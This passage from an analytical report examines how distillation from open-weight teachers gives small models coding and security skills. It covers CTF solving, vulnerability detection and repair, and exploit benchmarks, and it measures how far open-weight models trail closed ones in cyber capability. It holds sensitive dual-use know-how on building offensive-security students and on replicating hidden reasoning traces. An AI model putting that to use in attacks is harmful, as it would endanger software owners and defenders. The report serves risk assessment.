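where *v* runs over all tokens that could come next, and *P*ₛ and *P*ₜ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Training adds up this quantity over the tokens the student wrote and reduces it. Tool output stays in the history, but the student isn't trained to reproduce it.

Suppose an agent has just seen a test fail, and its next token will be "view", "edit" or "submit". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

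| Next token | Teacher | Student before | Contribution | Student after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| view | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.29 | 0.70 | −0.09 |
| edit | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| submit | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Sum | | | 0.61 | | 0.03 |

Almost all of the divergence comes from "edit", to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one. Forward KL would put most weight on "view", the teacher's most probable choice. Reverse KL therefore penalizes most heavily the mistakes the student is likely to make. It also lets a small student learn one good way of working without covering everything the teacher might do.

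Summing over every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of compute for long trajectories, so He et al. tried two shortcuts. One uses only the student's 128 most likely tokens. This loses almost nothing, because the student's top four tokens already held 98.4% of the teacher's probability on average. The other uses only the token that the student wrote. In the example, if the student wrote "edit", the training signal is log 0.15 − log 0.60 = −1.39, so "edit" becomes less likely. If it wrote "view", the signal is +0.98. The average of these signals over the student's choices is the negative of the reverse KL.

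Both shortcuts require the probability that the teacher assigns to text it didn't write. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute this by running the teacher once over the finished trajectory. Closed APIs mostly return only the text their own model writes, at best with the probabilities of a few alternatives, which isn't enough to score a student's work. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) avoids the need for probabilities by training a student that reviews code on actions its teacher has verified, starting from situations the student reached by itself. A closed model could therefore serve as the teacher, but the student wouldn't get detailed scores on its own tokens.

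### What on-policy distillation costs and gains

RL usually gives one reward for a whole attempt, which makes it hard to tell which step went wrong in a trajectory of 20,000 tokens. On-policy distillation instead scores every token. According to He et al., a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines found that this takes substantially less computing than RL to reach similar accuracy.

Their own results come from software repair. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, using 5,000 tasks, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks:

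| Training | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 35.9 |
| SFT on the teacher's trajectories | 54.8 | 34.5 |
| On-policy, 128 likeliest tokens | 60.5 | 39.4 |
| On-policy, written token only | 61.7 | 37.9 |

SFT made the student worse. He and colleagues had kept the teacher's failed attempts because they had also kept the student's, and they expect that SFT on successful attempts alone would do better. Alibaba had also trained this student thoroughly beforehand, so imitating another model's trajectories could have disrupted behavior that worked. For comparison, they list an RL run that reached 59.2 on Verified, but they don't give its cost.

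A run on about 4,000 other tasks took 1,024 GPU-hours. He and colleagues cut this to 416 by collecting all of the student's attempts before training and having the teacher score them once. The scoring took 48 of those hours. The student still improved on every test. If the GPUs were H100s, the 416-hour run would cost about $1,700 at Lambda's October 2026 price of $3.99 an hour.

The cheaper version also worked across model families. As a student, GLM-4.5-Air, which had been SERA's teacher, gained 3.9 points on Pro from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which splits text into tokens differently, and 1.7 points from GLM-5.2, from its own family. A cascade can therefore use this method even when the student's family has no suitable teacher.

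When GLM-4.5-Air was trained on the 128 most likely tokens, it began to repeat itself endlessly even as the training loss kept falling. This probably happened because the loss ignored all other tokens, so the student could lower it by moving probability to tokens the teacher never scored. Training on only the written token remained stable. A builder has to test the agent on real tasks to notice such a failure.

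Developers of open-weight models mainly use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models, according to He and colleagues, who cite reports from Xiaomi and the GLM team among others. The developers train several specialists, usually with RL, and then distill them all into one student of the same size. Used this way, on-policy distillation helps produce the large models at the top of a cascade, rather than shrinking them to run on other people's hardware.

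### What students learn least well in long tasks

Students fall further behind their teachers as tasks get harder. Nvidia's agent did best when it answered without a reasoning trace, a mode it had learned from Qwen3.5-122B. It reached 86% of that teacher's score on SWE-bench Verified but only 69% on SWE-bench Pro, where it solved 36.8% of the tasks and the teacher solved 53.6%. Distillation had closed about a third of the original gap. Another agent of the same size, trained on about 71,000 Python trajectories, scored slightly higher than Nvidia's on Verified, according to its developers. On Pro it failed so often that Ahmad and colleagues couldn't obtain a meaningful score, though an unfamiliar harness may have contributed.

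Ebrahimi and colleagues saw a similar decline, with their student gaining 5.0 points on Verified and 1.2 on Pro. They also had it build complete software projects from a written specification, starting with an empty folder. Its score rose two to three points with two harnesses and fell about three points with two others. Practice at changing existing code apparently doesn't teach an agent to plan a new system.

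Long reasoning was also hard to pass on. Nvidia's agent could write out its reasoning first, a skill it learned from MiniMax-M2.5, the stronger of its two teachers. In this mode it scored 33.4% on Pro, 3.4 points lower than without reasoning. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that it needed more training to use its reasoning well.

Some of what students learn is specific to the harness they trained in. SERA's agent depends on the exact tools and formatting in its training data, and even slight differences can leave it stuck checking the same edit repeatedly. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, it tried to call a "submit" tool that didn't exist. Ahmad and colleagues found that students scored 0.7 to 4.6 points lower in a harness other than the one they had trained in. This dependence isn't inevitable, since Ebrahimi and colleagues' student improved at repairs in all four harnesses they tried, with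 the largest gains in harnesses absent from its new training data.

Context length may be the easiest weakness to fix, though the fix requires more memory. Shen and colleagues trained their students on contexts of at most 32,000 tokens. Within that limit, a student specialized in Sympy, a mathematics library, beat its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, on Sympy tasks by 51.1% to 48.9%. When both could use 64,000 tokens, the teacher rose to 56.0% and the student fell to 48.0%.

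## Models trained from open teachers for security work

Step 4 of the argument holds that coding ability carries over to finding and exploiting flaws in software. Tests on small models suggest that it carries over poorly by itself, but that training on a few hundred to a few thousand examples of security work can add a good deal. How much depends on the skill, and discussions of AI and hacking often lump three together:

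- Spotting a flaw in given code. The model reads a piece of a program and judges whether it is vulnerable, and in what way.
- Solving a contained practice challenge. In capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, players attack a deliberately vulnerable program or server to find a hidden string, the flag.
- Carrying a long attack through. The attacker faces a real system that nobody has prepared as a puzzle, and has to link many steps without knowing whether a way in exists.

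Distilled students have gained the first two skills and become better at repairing vulnerable software. None of the projects described here tested a student on the third skill.

### Coding agents on security challenges

One direct test of step 4 is to give security challenges to a model trained to repair software. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Amazon, did this with SWE-agent-LM, a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On 323 CTF challenges, the 32B agent solved 12.7%, while an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. The 7B agent solved none, while the ordinary 7B model solved 10.8%.

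Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skill at debugging doesn't transfer to security, but their evidence is weaker than that because the 7B agent failed to follow basic instructions in the new setting, much as SERA's agent got stuck outside the harness it had trained in. The results after all four models trained on the same CTF examples are more informative. The 7B agent scored 16.7% and the ordinary 7B model 16.8%, while the 32B agent scored 26.3% and the ordinary 32B model 27.9%. Practice at software repair had given the agents no advantage, though these were narrow coding agents from early 2025, and a model near the frontier in coding may behave differently.

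### Spotting flaws in given code

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, trained a 7B student to detect vulnerabilities. Their teachers were R1 and QwQ-32B, the same two that OpenThoughts had used, and their base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They started with about 13,000 code samples, roughly half of them vulnerable, and built the training data as follows:

1. Each teacher analyzed every sample eight times, and the group kept the shortest trace that reached the right verdict.
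2. Where every attempt failed, the group wrote advice on how to analyze that type of flaw and asked the teachers again. This produced about 30% more usable examples. The group then deleted the advice, so the student saw only the code and the reasoning.
3. R1 condensed the traces, and the student trained on the short versions after the long ones.

The student had a higher F1 score, which penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, than its base model, both teachers, and the closed models OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its answers averaged only 362 tokens.

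A model trained on the filtered and corrected traces did better than one trained on the raw traces, whereas filtering out wrong answers had done little for student models in mathematics. The security comparison can't separate the effect of the filtering from that of the added advice. Nie and colleagues think errors did more damage here because the small base model lacked security knowledge and had to learn it from the traces. Their explanation fits Kim and colleagues' finding that distillation extends what a student can solve only when the teacher's text contains something new to the student. It also fits an experiment in which adding Sky-T1's 17,000 general traces, or only the coding ones, didn't help the student detect vulnerabilities.

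The student may have outperformed the closed models partly because it had trained on similar samples. The training and test samples were different, but most came from the same collections. The student also did well on Java, a language it hadn't trained on, but all the Java samples came from Juliet, a suite of artificial test programs. Juliet's C and C++ samples were in the training data.

The tests on whole projects are more convincing. Nie and colleagues added a program that fetches related functions, then ran the student on five real software projects in which DARPA, the US defense research agency, had planted flaws for a contest. The student found about as many flaws as the closed models did, except in the web server Nginx, and raised fewer false alarms. In one project, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions as vulnerable, too many to check. The student's system also found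 15 previously unreported flaws in the current versions of five popular projects.

To work on whole projects, the student had to learn to request more code when it needed it. Nie and colleagues took the training trajectories for this from o3 because it used tools better than R1 or QwQ. The student therefore learned from the open teachers how to judge code it was given, but its work on whole projects also depended on o3, a closed model.

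### Solving practice challenges

CTF challenges are hard to turn into training data because organizers usually shut down the servers after a contest. Cyber-Zero generates the data without those servers. Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 write-ups in which players explain how they solved a challenge, and used two copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open-weight model without R1's reasoning training, to simulate an attempt at each challenge. One copy played the contestant. The other was given the write-up and played the computer, inventing plausible output for each command and giving a hint when the contestant got stuck. The group removed runs that missed the flag, broke the format or strayed from the write-up, which left 9,464 trajectories short enough to train on.

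The same team took the opposite approach in a second paper, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They rebuilt 658 old challenges as working environments so that a teacher could really attempt them. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, another open-weight model, solved 274. The team kept at most two successful runs per challenge, which left 486 trajectories.

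Both projects fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and tested it on three sets of challenges: InterCode-CTF at high-school level, NYU CTF at university level and Cybench at professional level. The table gives the percentage solved on the first attempt.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (91) | NYU CTF (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base model) | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| Student, Cyber-Zero | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
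| Student, CTF-Dojo | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (teacher of both) | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder (teacher, CTF-Dojo) | 70.3 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 24.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 85.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 39.0 |

*Cyber-Zero* gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a higher total, 43.3, but 39.0 is the figure that matches the three separate scores.

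The totals understate the gap between the students and the closed models, because all the models did well on the high-school challenges. Those account for 75 of the 108 challenges the Cyber-Zero student solved. On Cybench, that student improved from two solved challenges to seven, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved twelve.

Both students also beat their teachers overall, though not DeepSeek-V3 on Cybench. They could do so because the teachers had help from write-ups by human players. In Cyber-Zero, the hints came from these write-ups. Zhuo and colleagues also gave the teachers write-ups for some of the CTF-Dojo challenges, then deleted them from the trajectories. Across six models, having a write-up raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217. The students therefore learned partly from the published experience of human players, which the teachers had turned into worked examples.

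Training was cheap. By the rule of thumb used for R1's students, CTF-Dojo's run would have taken about 4 H100 hours ($17 at Lambda's October 2026 price) and Cyber-Zero's about 83 hours ($330), even if every trajectory had filled the limit of 32,768 tokens. These estimates exclude the cost of generating the trajectories and of the failed attempts. The team also chose open teachers because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation.

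On-policy distillation has since reached this field too. *CT0* (2026) describes a student of about 4 billion parameters that learned from a larger open teacher in a few GPU-days on one workstation. The student practiced on 55 CTF tasks, with Cybench kept out of the training data. An outsider couldn't repeat the project with that much compute alone, because it also used private security trajectories from the company Alias Robotics.

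The 2025 scores are out of date. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 when the two Amazon papers came out in August 2025, and in 2026 it reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. A student that came within six points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on CTF challenges would trail a model like Mythos by more than that. Cybench remains useful for small models such as *CT0*'s, but researchers now test stronger models on benchmarks built from real software, including SEC-bench and ExploitBench.

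### What the practice scores measure

Contamination may inflate such scores. The challenges and their solutions have been on the web for years, so a model may have memorized answers during pretraining. Both Amazon projects removed material from their own training data that overlapped with the tests, but they couldn't remove it from Qwen3's. Contamination probably inflates the absolute scores more than the gains, since the base model was trained on the same web pages before fine-tuning. Some of the gain could still come from students getting better at using what they memorized.

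A practice challenge also differs from a real target because it always has a solution, it is small enough for one person to solve in a contest, and the player knows to stop on finding the flag. Only 42 of the 323 test challenges involve exploiting a compiled program, and the rest include many puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that skill at CTF tasks transfers poorly to real software.

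Some of the improvement could also come from the students' familiarity with the harness, or scaffolding. Every model in the table used the same harness, EnIGMA+, with at most 40 turns, so a better harness can't account for the difference between a student and its base model. But the students had trained on trajectories in the format of EnIGMA+ or its predecessor, so they knew how to operate it. The 7B coding agent's rise from zero to the level of an ordinary model shows how large this effect can be.

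Familiarity with the harness can hardly be the whole explanation, because scores kept rising long after a student would have learned the format. Cyber-Zero's 14B student scored 5.7% on NYU CTF with one trajectory per write-up and 9.9% with three. It also stayed ahead of its base model when both had up to five attempts at each challenge. Five attempts are too few to show whether training made new challenges solvable or only made success more frequent, a distinction Kim and colleagues tested with 256 attempts.

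### Repairing real software

Lbath and colleagues, some of whom work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trained student models on real C and C++ projects. They had AI agents plant vulnerabilities in the code and kept a vulnerability only if the project still passed its own tests and a test input triggered the fault in the altered version but not in the original. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 passed. A teacher model then tried to repair the planted flaws, and its successful trajectories became the training data.

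The study compared an open teacher, Google's Gemma 4 31B, which supplied 880 trajectories, with a closed one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which supplied 1,194. The students were three sizes of Gemma 4. The largest was the same model as the open teacher, so in that pairing it learned from its own successes. SEC-bench tests repairs of 150 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and PatchEval tests repairs of 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python, none of which appeared in the training data.

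| Student | Teacher | SEC-bench before | SEC-bench after | PatchEval before | PatchEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | 8.7 | 16.0 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 12.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 31B | 58.0 | 64.7 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
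| Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4-mini | 58.0 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 14.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini scored 74.0 on SEC-bench and 13.0 on PatchEval, so its largest student nearly matched it on one test and slightly passed it on the other. GPT-5.4-mini is one of OpenAI's smaller models, so this result doesn't place the student near the closed frontier of August 2026. With the open teacher, the same student gained less than half as much on SEC-bench and almost nothing on PatchEval.

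The size of the student mattered far more than the choice of teacher. After training, the 12B model still scored more than 40 points below the 31B model without distillation on SEC-bench. This is evidence against the idea that distillation can give a strong model's security skill to models small enough to run on any desktop computer. The smallest student solved none of the nine tasks its base model had solved, and learned to solve only 14% of the tasks that the teacher could solve and the base model couldn't.

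Lbath and colleagues also found that the untrained 12B model kept editing code without checking the result, and completed a cycle of editing and testing on only 20.7% of tasks. Training raised this to 82.7%, but the model's success rate on tasks where it completed a cycle hardly changed. It had learned a better routine but no obvious new skill at repair. The 31B model already checked its work, and after it learned from GPT-5.4-mini, its success rate when it did so rose by 10.1 percentage points.

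Very small datasets either didn't help or made the student worse. After training on 220 trajectories from the open teacher, the 12B student scored 3.6% on SEC-bench, lower than before the training. CTF-Dojo's 14B student gained nothing from its first 100 trajectories. SERA's student, which was trained for ordinary software repair, had already improved with 400.

### Full reasoning traces against summaries

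In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported an experiment on whether showing customers summaries instead of full reasoning traces affects the cyber skill of models trained on them. A model from Astra, the company's strongest family, did coding and defensive security work. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries a customer would see and one on the exact traces. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) explains that both students were trained with supervised fine-tuning, followed by a light round of reinforcement learning.

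The percentage scores below come from the Japanese news article *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting known weaknesses in software such as browser components, and SEC-bench Pro also tests cyber skill. The reasoning limit is the most text a student could write, measured in weighted tokens.

| Stage | Reasoning limit | Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
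|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 520,000 | ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| After SFT | 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| After RL | 520,000 | ExploitBench | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| After RL | 520,000 | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| After RL | 16,000 | ExploitBench | 18.0 | 13.6 |

The student trained on full traces did better than the one trained on summaries when it had plenty of room to reason. Under a tight limit it did worse, probably because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of space before finishing. RL narrowed the gap between the two students from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro but widened it on ExploitBench.

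Neither 日本時事新聞 nor O’Shei gives the number of training examples, the size of the students or their scores before training. Without those numbers, the experiment allows a comparison between two kinds of data, but not an estimate of what such a student would cost or how much of its skill it had before training.

This result supports step 4 more strongly than any other in this area, because the students trained on coding and defensive work but the tests included exploitation. OpenAI concludes that enough full traces from permitted work can teach skills beyond that work. A builder wouldn't need a teacher that complies with requests for attacks. The experiment doesn't show that coding traces alone would have been enough, because the training data also included security work.

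An open-weight teacher's traces are fully visible, so if an open model did this kind of work as well as Astra does, any builder could train on its reasoning, which is the more useful kind of data. OpenAI has a commercial reason to stress the value of hidden traces, but SERA's student also learned almost nothing from an open teacher's commands without the reasoning.

Visible reasoning doesn't make up for a weak teacher, however. GPT-5.4-mini's full reasoning is presumably hidden, like that of OpenAI's other models, yet the larger CyberForge students improved more with it as their teacher than with the open Gemma. Some of that gap could have other causes, because GPT-5.4-mini also supplied more examples and the largest Gemma student was its own teacher in the open-teacher runs. Until an open model is as good as the closed ones, a builder may have to choose between full traces from one model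 and better work from another.

### Long attacks

The training data for most of these students covers much less than a real intrusion involves. Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo capped every run at 40 turns and discarded trajectories longer than 32,768 tokens. CyberForge's agents worked on a planted flaw in a container without network access. OpenAI let its students reason for much longer, but ExploitBench starts from known weaknesses.

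Closed models have gone further. Lbath and colleagues report that during an evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's models found several unknown flaws and combined them to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody has published evidence that a distilled student can do anything similar. There is some reason to doubt that a small one could, since Nvidia's coding agent fell further behind its teacher on longer, harder repairs.

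DeepSeek-V3, R1 and QwQ were general models with some incidental knowledge of security, but newer potential teachers are being trained for it directly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes RL in which the model has to reproduce a specific known bug in a real project and a program checks that it reproduced the right one. A public bug-finding service supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases, far more than the few hundred challenges in CTF-Dojo. If the weights of a model trained this way are public, its students can learn from a teacher trained on real software, and builders will depend less on human write-ups to get good examples from it.

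## How far open-weight models trail in cyber capability

A cascade can't start from a better teacher than the best model with public weights, so the argument about cyber capability depends on how far that model trails the closed frontier. Most estimates from 2026 put the cyber lag at four to seven months. To measure it, an evaluator scores an open-weight model on a set of security tests, finds the earliest closed model that did at least as well, and subtracts the release dates:

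$$\text{lag} = t_{\text{open}} - \min\{\,t_c : S_c \geq S_{\text{open}}\,\}$$

Here *S* is a score, *t* is a release date, and *c* runs over the closed models that took the same tests.

### AISI's measurements

In July 2026 AISI published results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One set of tests had 70 narrow tasks on skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest 8 call for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both came out 4.3 months earlier, on February 5.

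AISI also tested whether the models could complete a long attack, the skill that nobody has yet shown in a distilled student, using simulated networks called cyber ranges that have vulnerabilities along a planned route. The Last Ones range imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which dates from November 24, 2025, so the lag on this test was 6.7 months.

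AISI therefore gives the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing is clearest on the short tasks, where V4-Pro also trailed by only five months. GLM-5.2's lag of 6.7 months on the range is within the 2025 figures. V4-Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the closed frontier, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was at least seven months.

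AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. When a model stalls on a range, it is unclear whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. However, AISI didn't tune its setup to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the allowance to 50 million tokens per narrow task and used the full set of 96 tasks.

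The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real computing costs may differ.

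### Why the estimates differ

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from exam grading, to combine results from several benchmarks. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time, the higher-scoring one solves it 91% of the time.

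Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and also has a version for cybersecurity. A study reported by 4o4 AI instead rated 291 security tasks by how long they take human professionals, and compared models by the task length at which they succeed half the time.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
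| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | below Sonnet 4.5 | 7 or more |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Task-length study, cyber | GLM-5 | – | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 |
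| Epoch AI, general index | average since January 2026 | – | 4 |

Epoch's estimate of the cyber lag looks longer than AISI's mainly because Epoch seems to count to a later date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 in March and GPT-5.5 at 162 in April. They describe this as the level of the closed frontier six to seven months ago, which fits a count back from October, when they were writing. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August, as AISI does, gives a lag of four to five months.

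The lag at release measures how long defenders with access to the closed model had to prepare. The October figure measures how outdated the best open-weight model had become, and it grows every day until a better one appears. By October, the closed frontier had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

A small difference in scores can change the measured lag by months, because strong closed models come out at irregular intervals. On Epoch's general index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had scored 150.0. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have tied with GPT-5 and its lag would have been more than eight months.

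The choice of tests matters too. CAISI's mathematics tests were too easy to separate the models, and GLM-5.2 even beat Opus 4.8 on two of the three, by 98.6 to 97.1 and by 97.8 to 95.7. In software engineering, the gap depended on whether the test was public:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
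| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (public, security challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (public, exploit development) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI built the test and keeps it private, so models can't have seen the answers in training. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Step 1 of the cyber argument, that an open-weight model reaches the closed frontier in coding, is therefore hard to establish from public scores alone.

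The cyber lag has narrowed, but the general lag hasn't. Epoch AI estimated the general lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber work than in CAISI's tests as a whole, so the cyber lag probably narrowed because developers concentrated on coding and security, rather than because open-weight models were catching up in everything.

### What a few months' lead can contain

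A four-month lag can mean a large difference in ability. The best closed models had improved sharply just before GLM-5.2 came out, with the arrival of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives partial credit for 16 milestones on the way to a full exploit. Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2.

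A month later Moonshot released Kimi K3 and announced that its weights would follow by July 27. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it outperformed GLM-5.2 but stayed well below the best closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, share of credit | 24% | 32% | 76% |
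| ExploitBench, flaws exploited to run arbitrary code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% comes from The Decoder. GLM-5.2's score is three points higher here than in CAISI's own report. The same test can give slightly different results each time it is run.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the step that lets an attacker take control of a target. All of its credit came from intermediate milestones. Its average on The Last Ones, by contrast, understates its ability, because it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

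Someone who can make many attempts cares more about the best run than the average. If every run had an independent 10% chance of success, ten runs would succeed at least once 65% of the time, and 22 runs about 90% of the time. But the 10% figure is a very rough estimate based on one success in ten runs, and failed runs on a real network might alert the defenders. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and it already has network access.

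They don't estimate a lag from these scores. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's position on CAISI's scale is based only on ExploitBench.

A measured lag also describes only the past. AISI cautioned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. About four months after that jump, GLM-5.3 came within five points of Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index, so the jump didn't lengthen the lag, at least on this measure.

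### Closed models that nobody outside has tested

All these calculations start from a closed model's release date, but its developer had the model before then. Tech Jack Solutions, summarizing Epoch's May 2026 analysis, notes that closed labs have advanced models they haven't released, so the true lag may exceed four months. Suppose a lab uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release. The open-weight developer is then seven months behind, minus any time it held its own model before publishing the weights.

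Mythos Preview was a partial exception. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic announced it in April but gave it only to selected defenders. Evaluators could include it in their comparisons, but ordinary customers couldn't use it.

A longer true lag doesn't necessarily give defenders more time, because software maintainers outside the lab can't use a model to find and fix flaws until they get access to it. The time a model spends inside the lab matters more for judging how quickly competitors can reproduce the lab's work.

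CAISI's comparisons also overstate what an ordinary customer can do with a closed model, because CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards to measure full capability. GLM-5.2 needed no such change for exploit development. It refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

### Which lag a cascade can shorten

A cascade from the best open-weight model can reduce the consumer-hardware lag, which is the time between a frontier model reaching some level of performance and a model that runs on one consumer graphics card matching it. It can't by itself reduce the cyber lag, because the teacher is already the best open-weight model, and a student that copies it perfectly reaches the same level at a later date.

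Some students have beaten their teachers on narrow tasks when builders selected the best of several answers, and RL can improve a student further. In CyberForge, the largest Gemma student improved even when it trained on its own successful attempts. The extra skill in such cases comes from checking and selecting attempts, or from practice, and the teacher's developer can use the same methods.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its findings up to the end of October 2026, contains no newer estimate, but Epoch AI's general index allows a rough update. In February 2026, the hosted version of a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights of a model that size take up about 18 GB, which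 fits on a high-end gaming card. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the lag was at least ten months, or longer if compression lowers the score.

That is close to the 2025 estimate, so it doesn't suggest that another half year of distillation shortened the consumer-hardware lag much. But this is based on only one model, and a better small one may have existed. The index also measures general ability, and a small model may be further behind in security work.

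If models that run on a consumer card trail the closed frontier by about ten to twelve months, and the best open-weight model trails it by about four, then the consumer-card models are six to eight months behind the best open-weight model. Even perfect, instant distillation would close only that gap, leaving them four months behind the frontier. Uren's picture of a Mythos-level model on every desk therefore requires both an open-weight model at that level and a student model that keeps nearly all of its teacher's skill at a fraction of the size.

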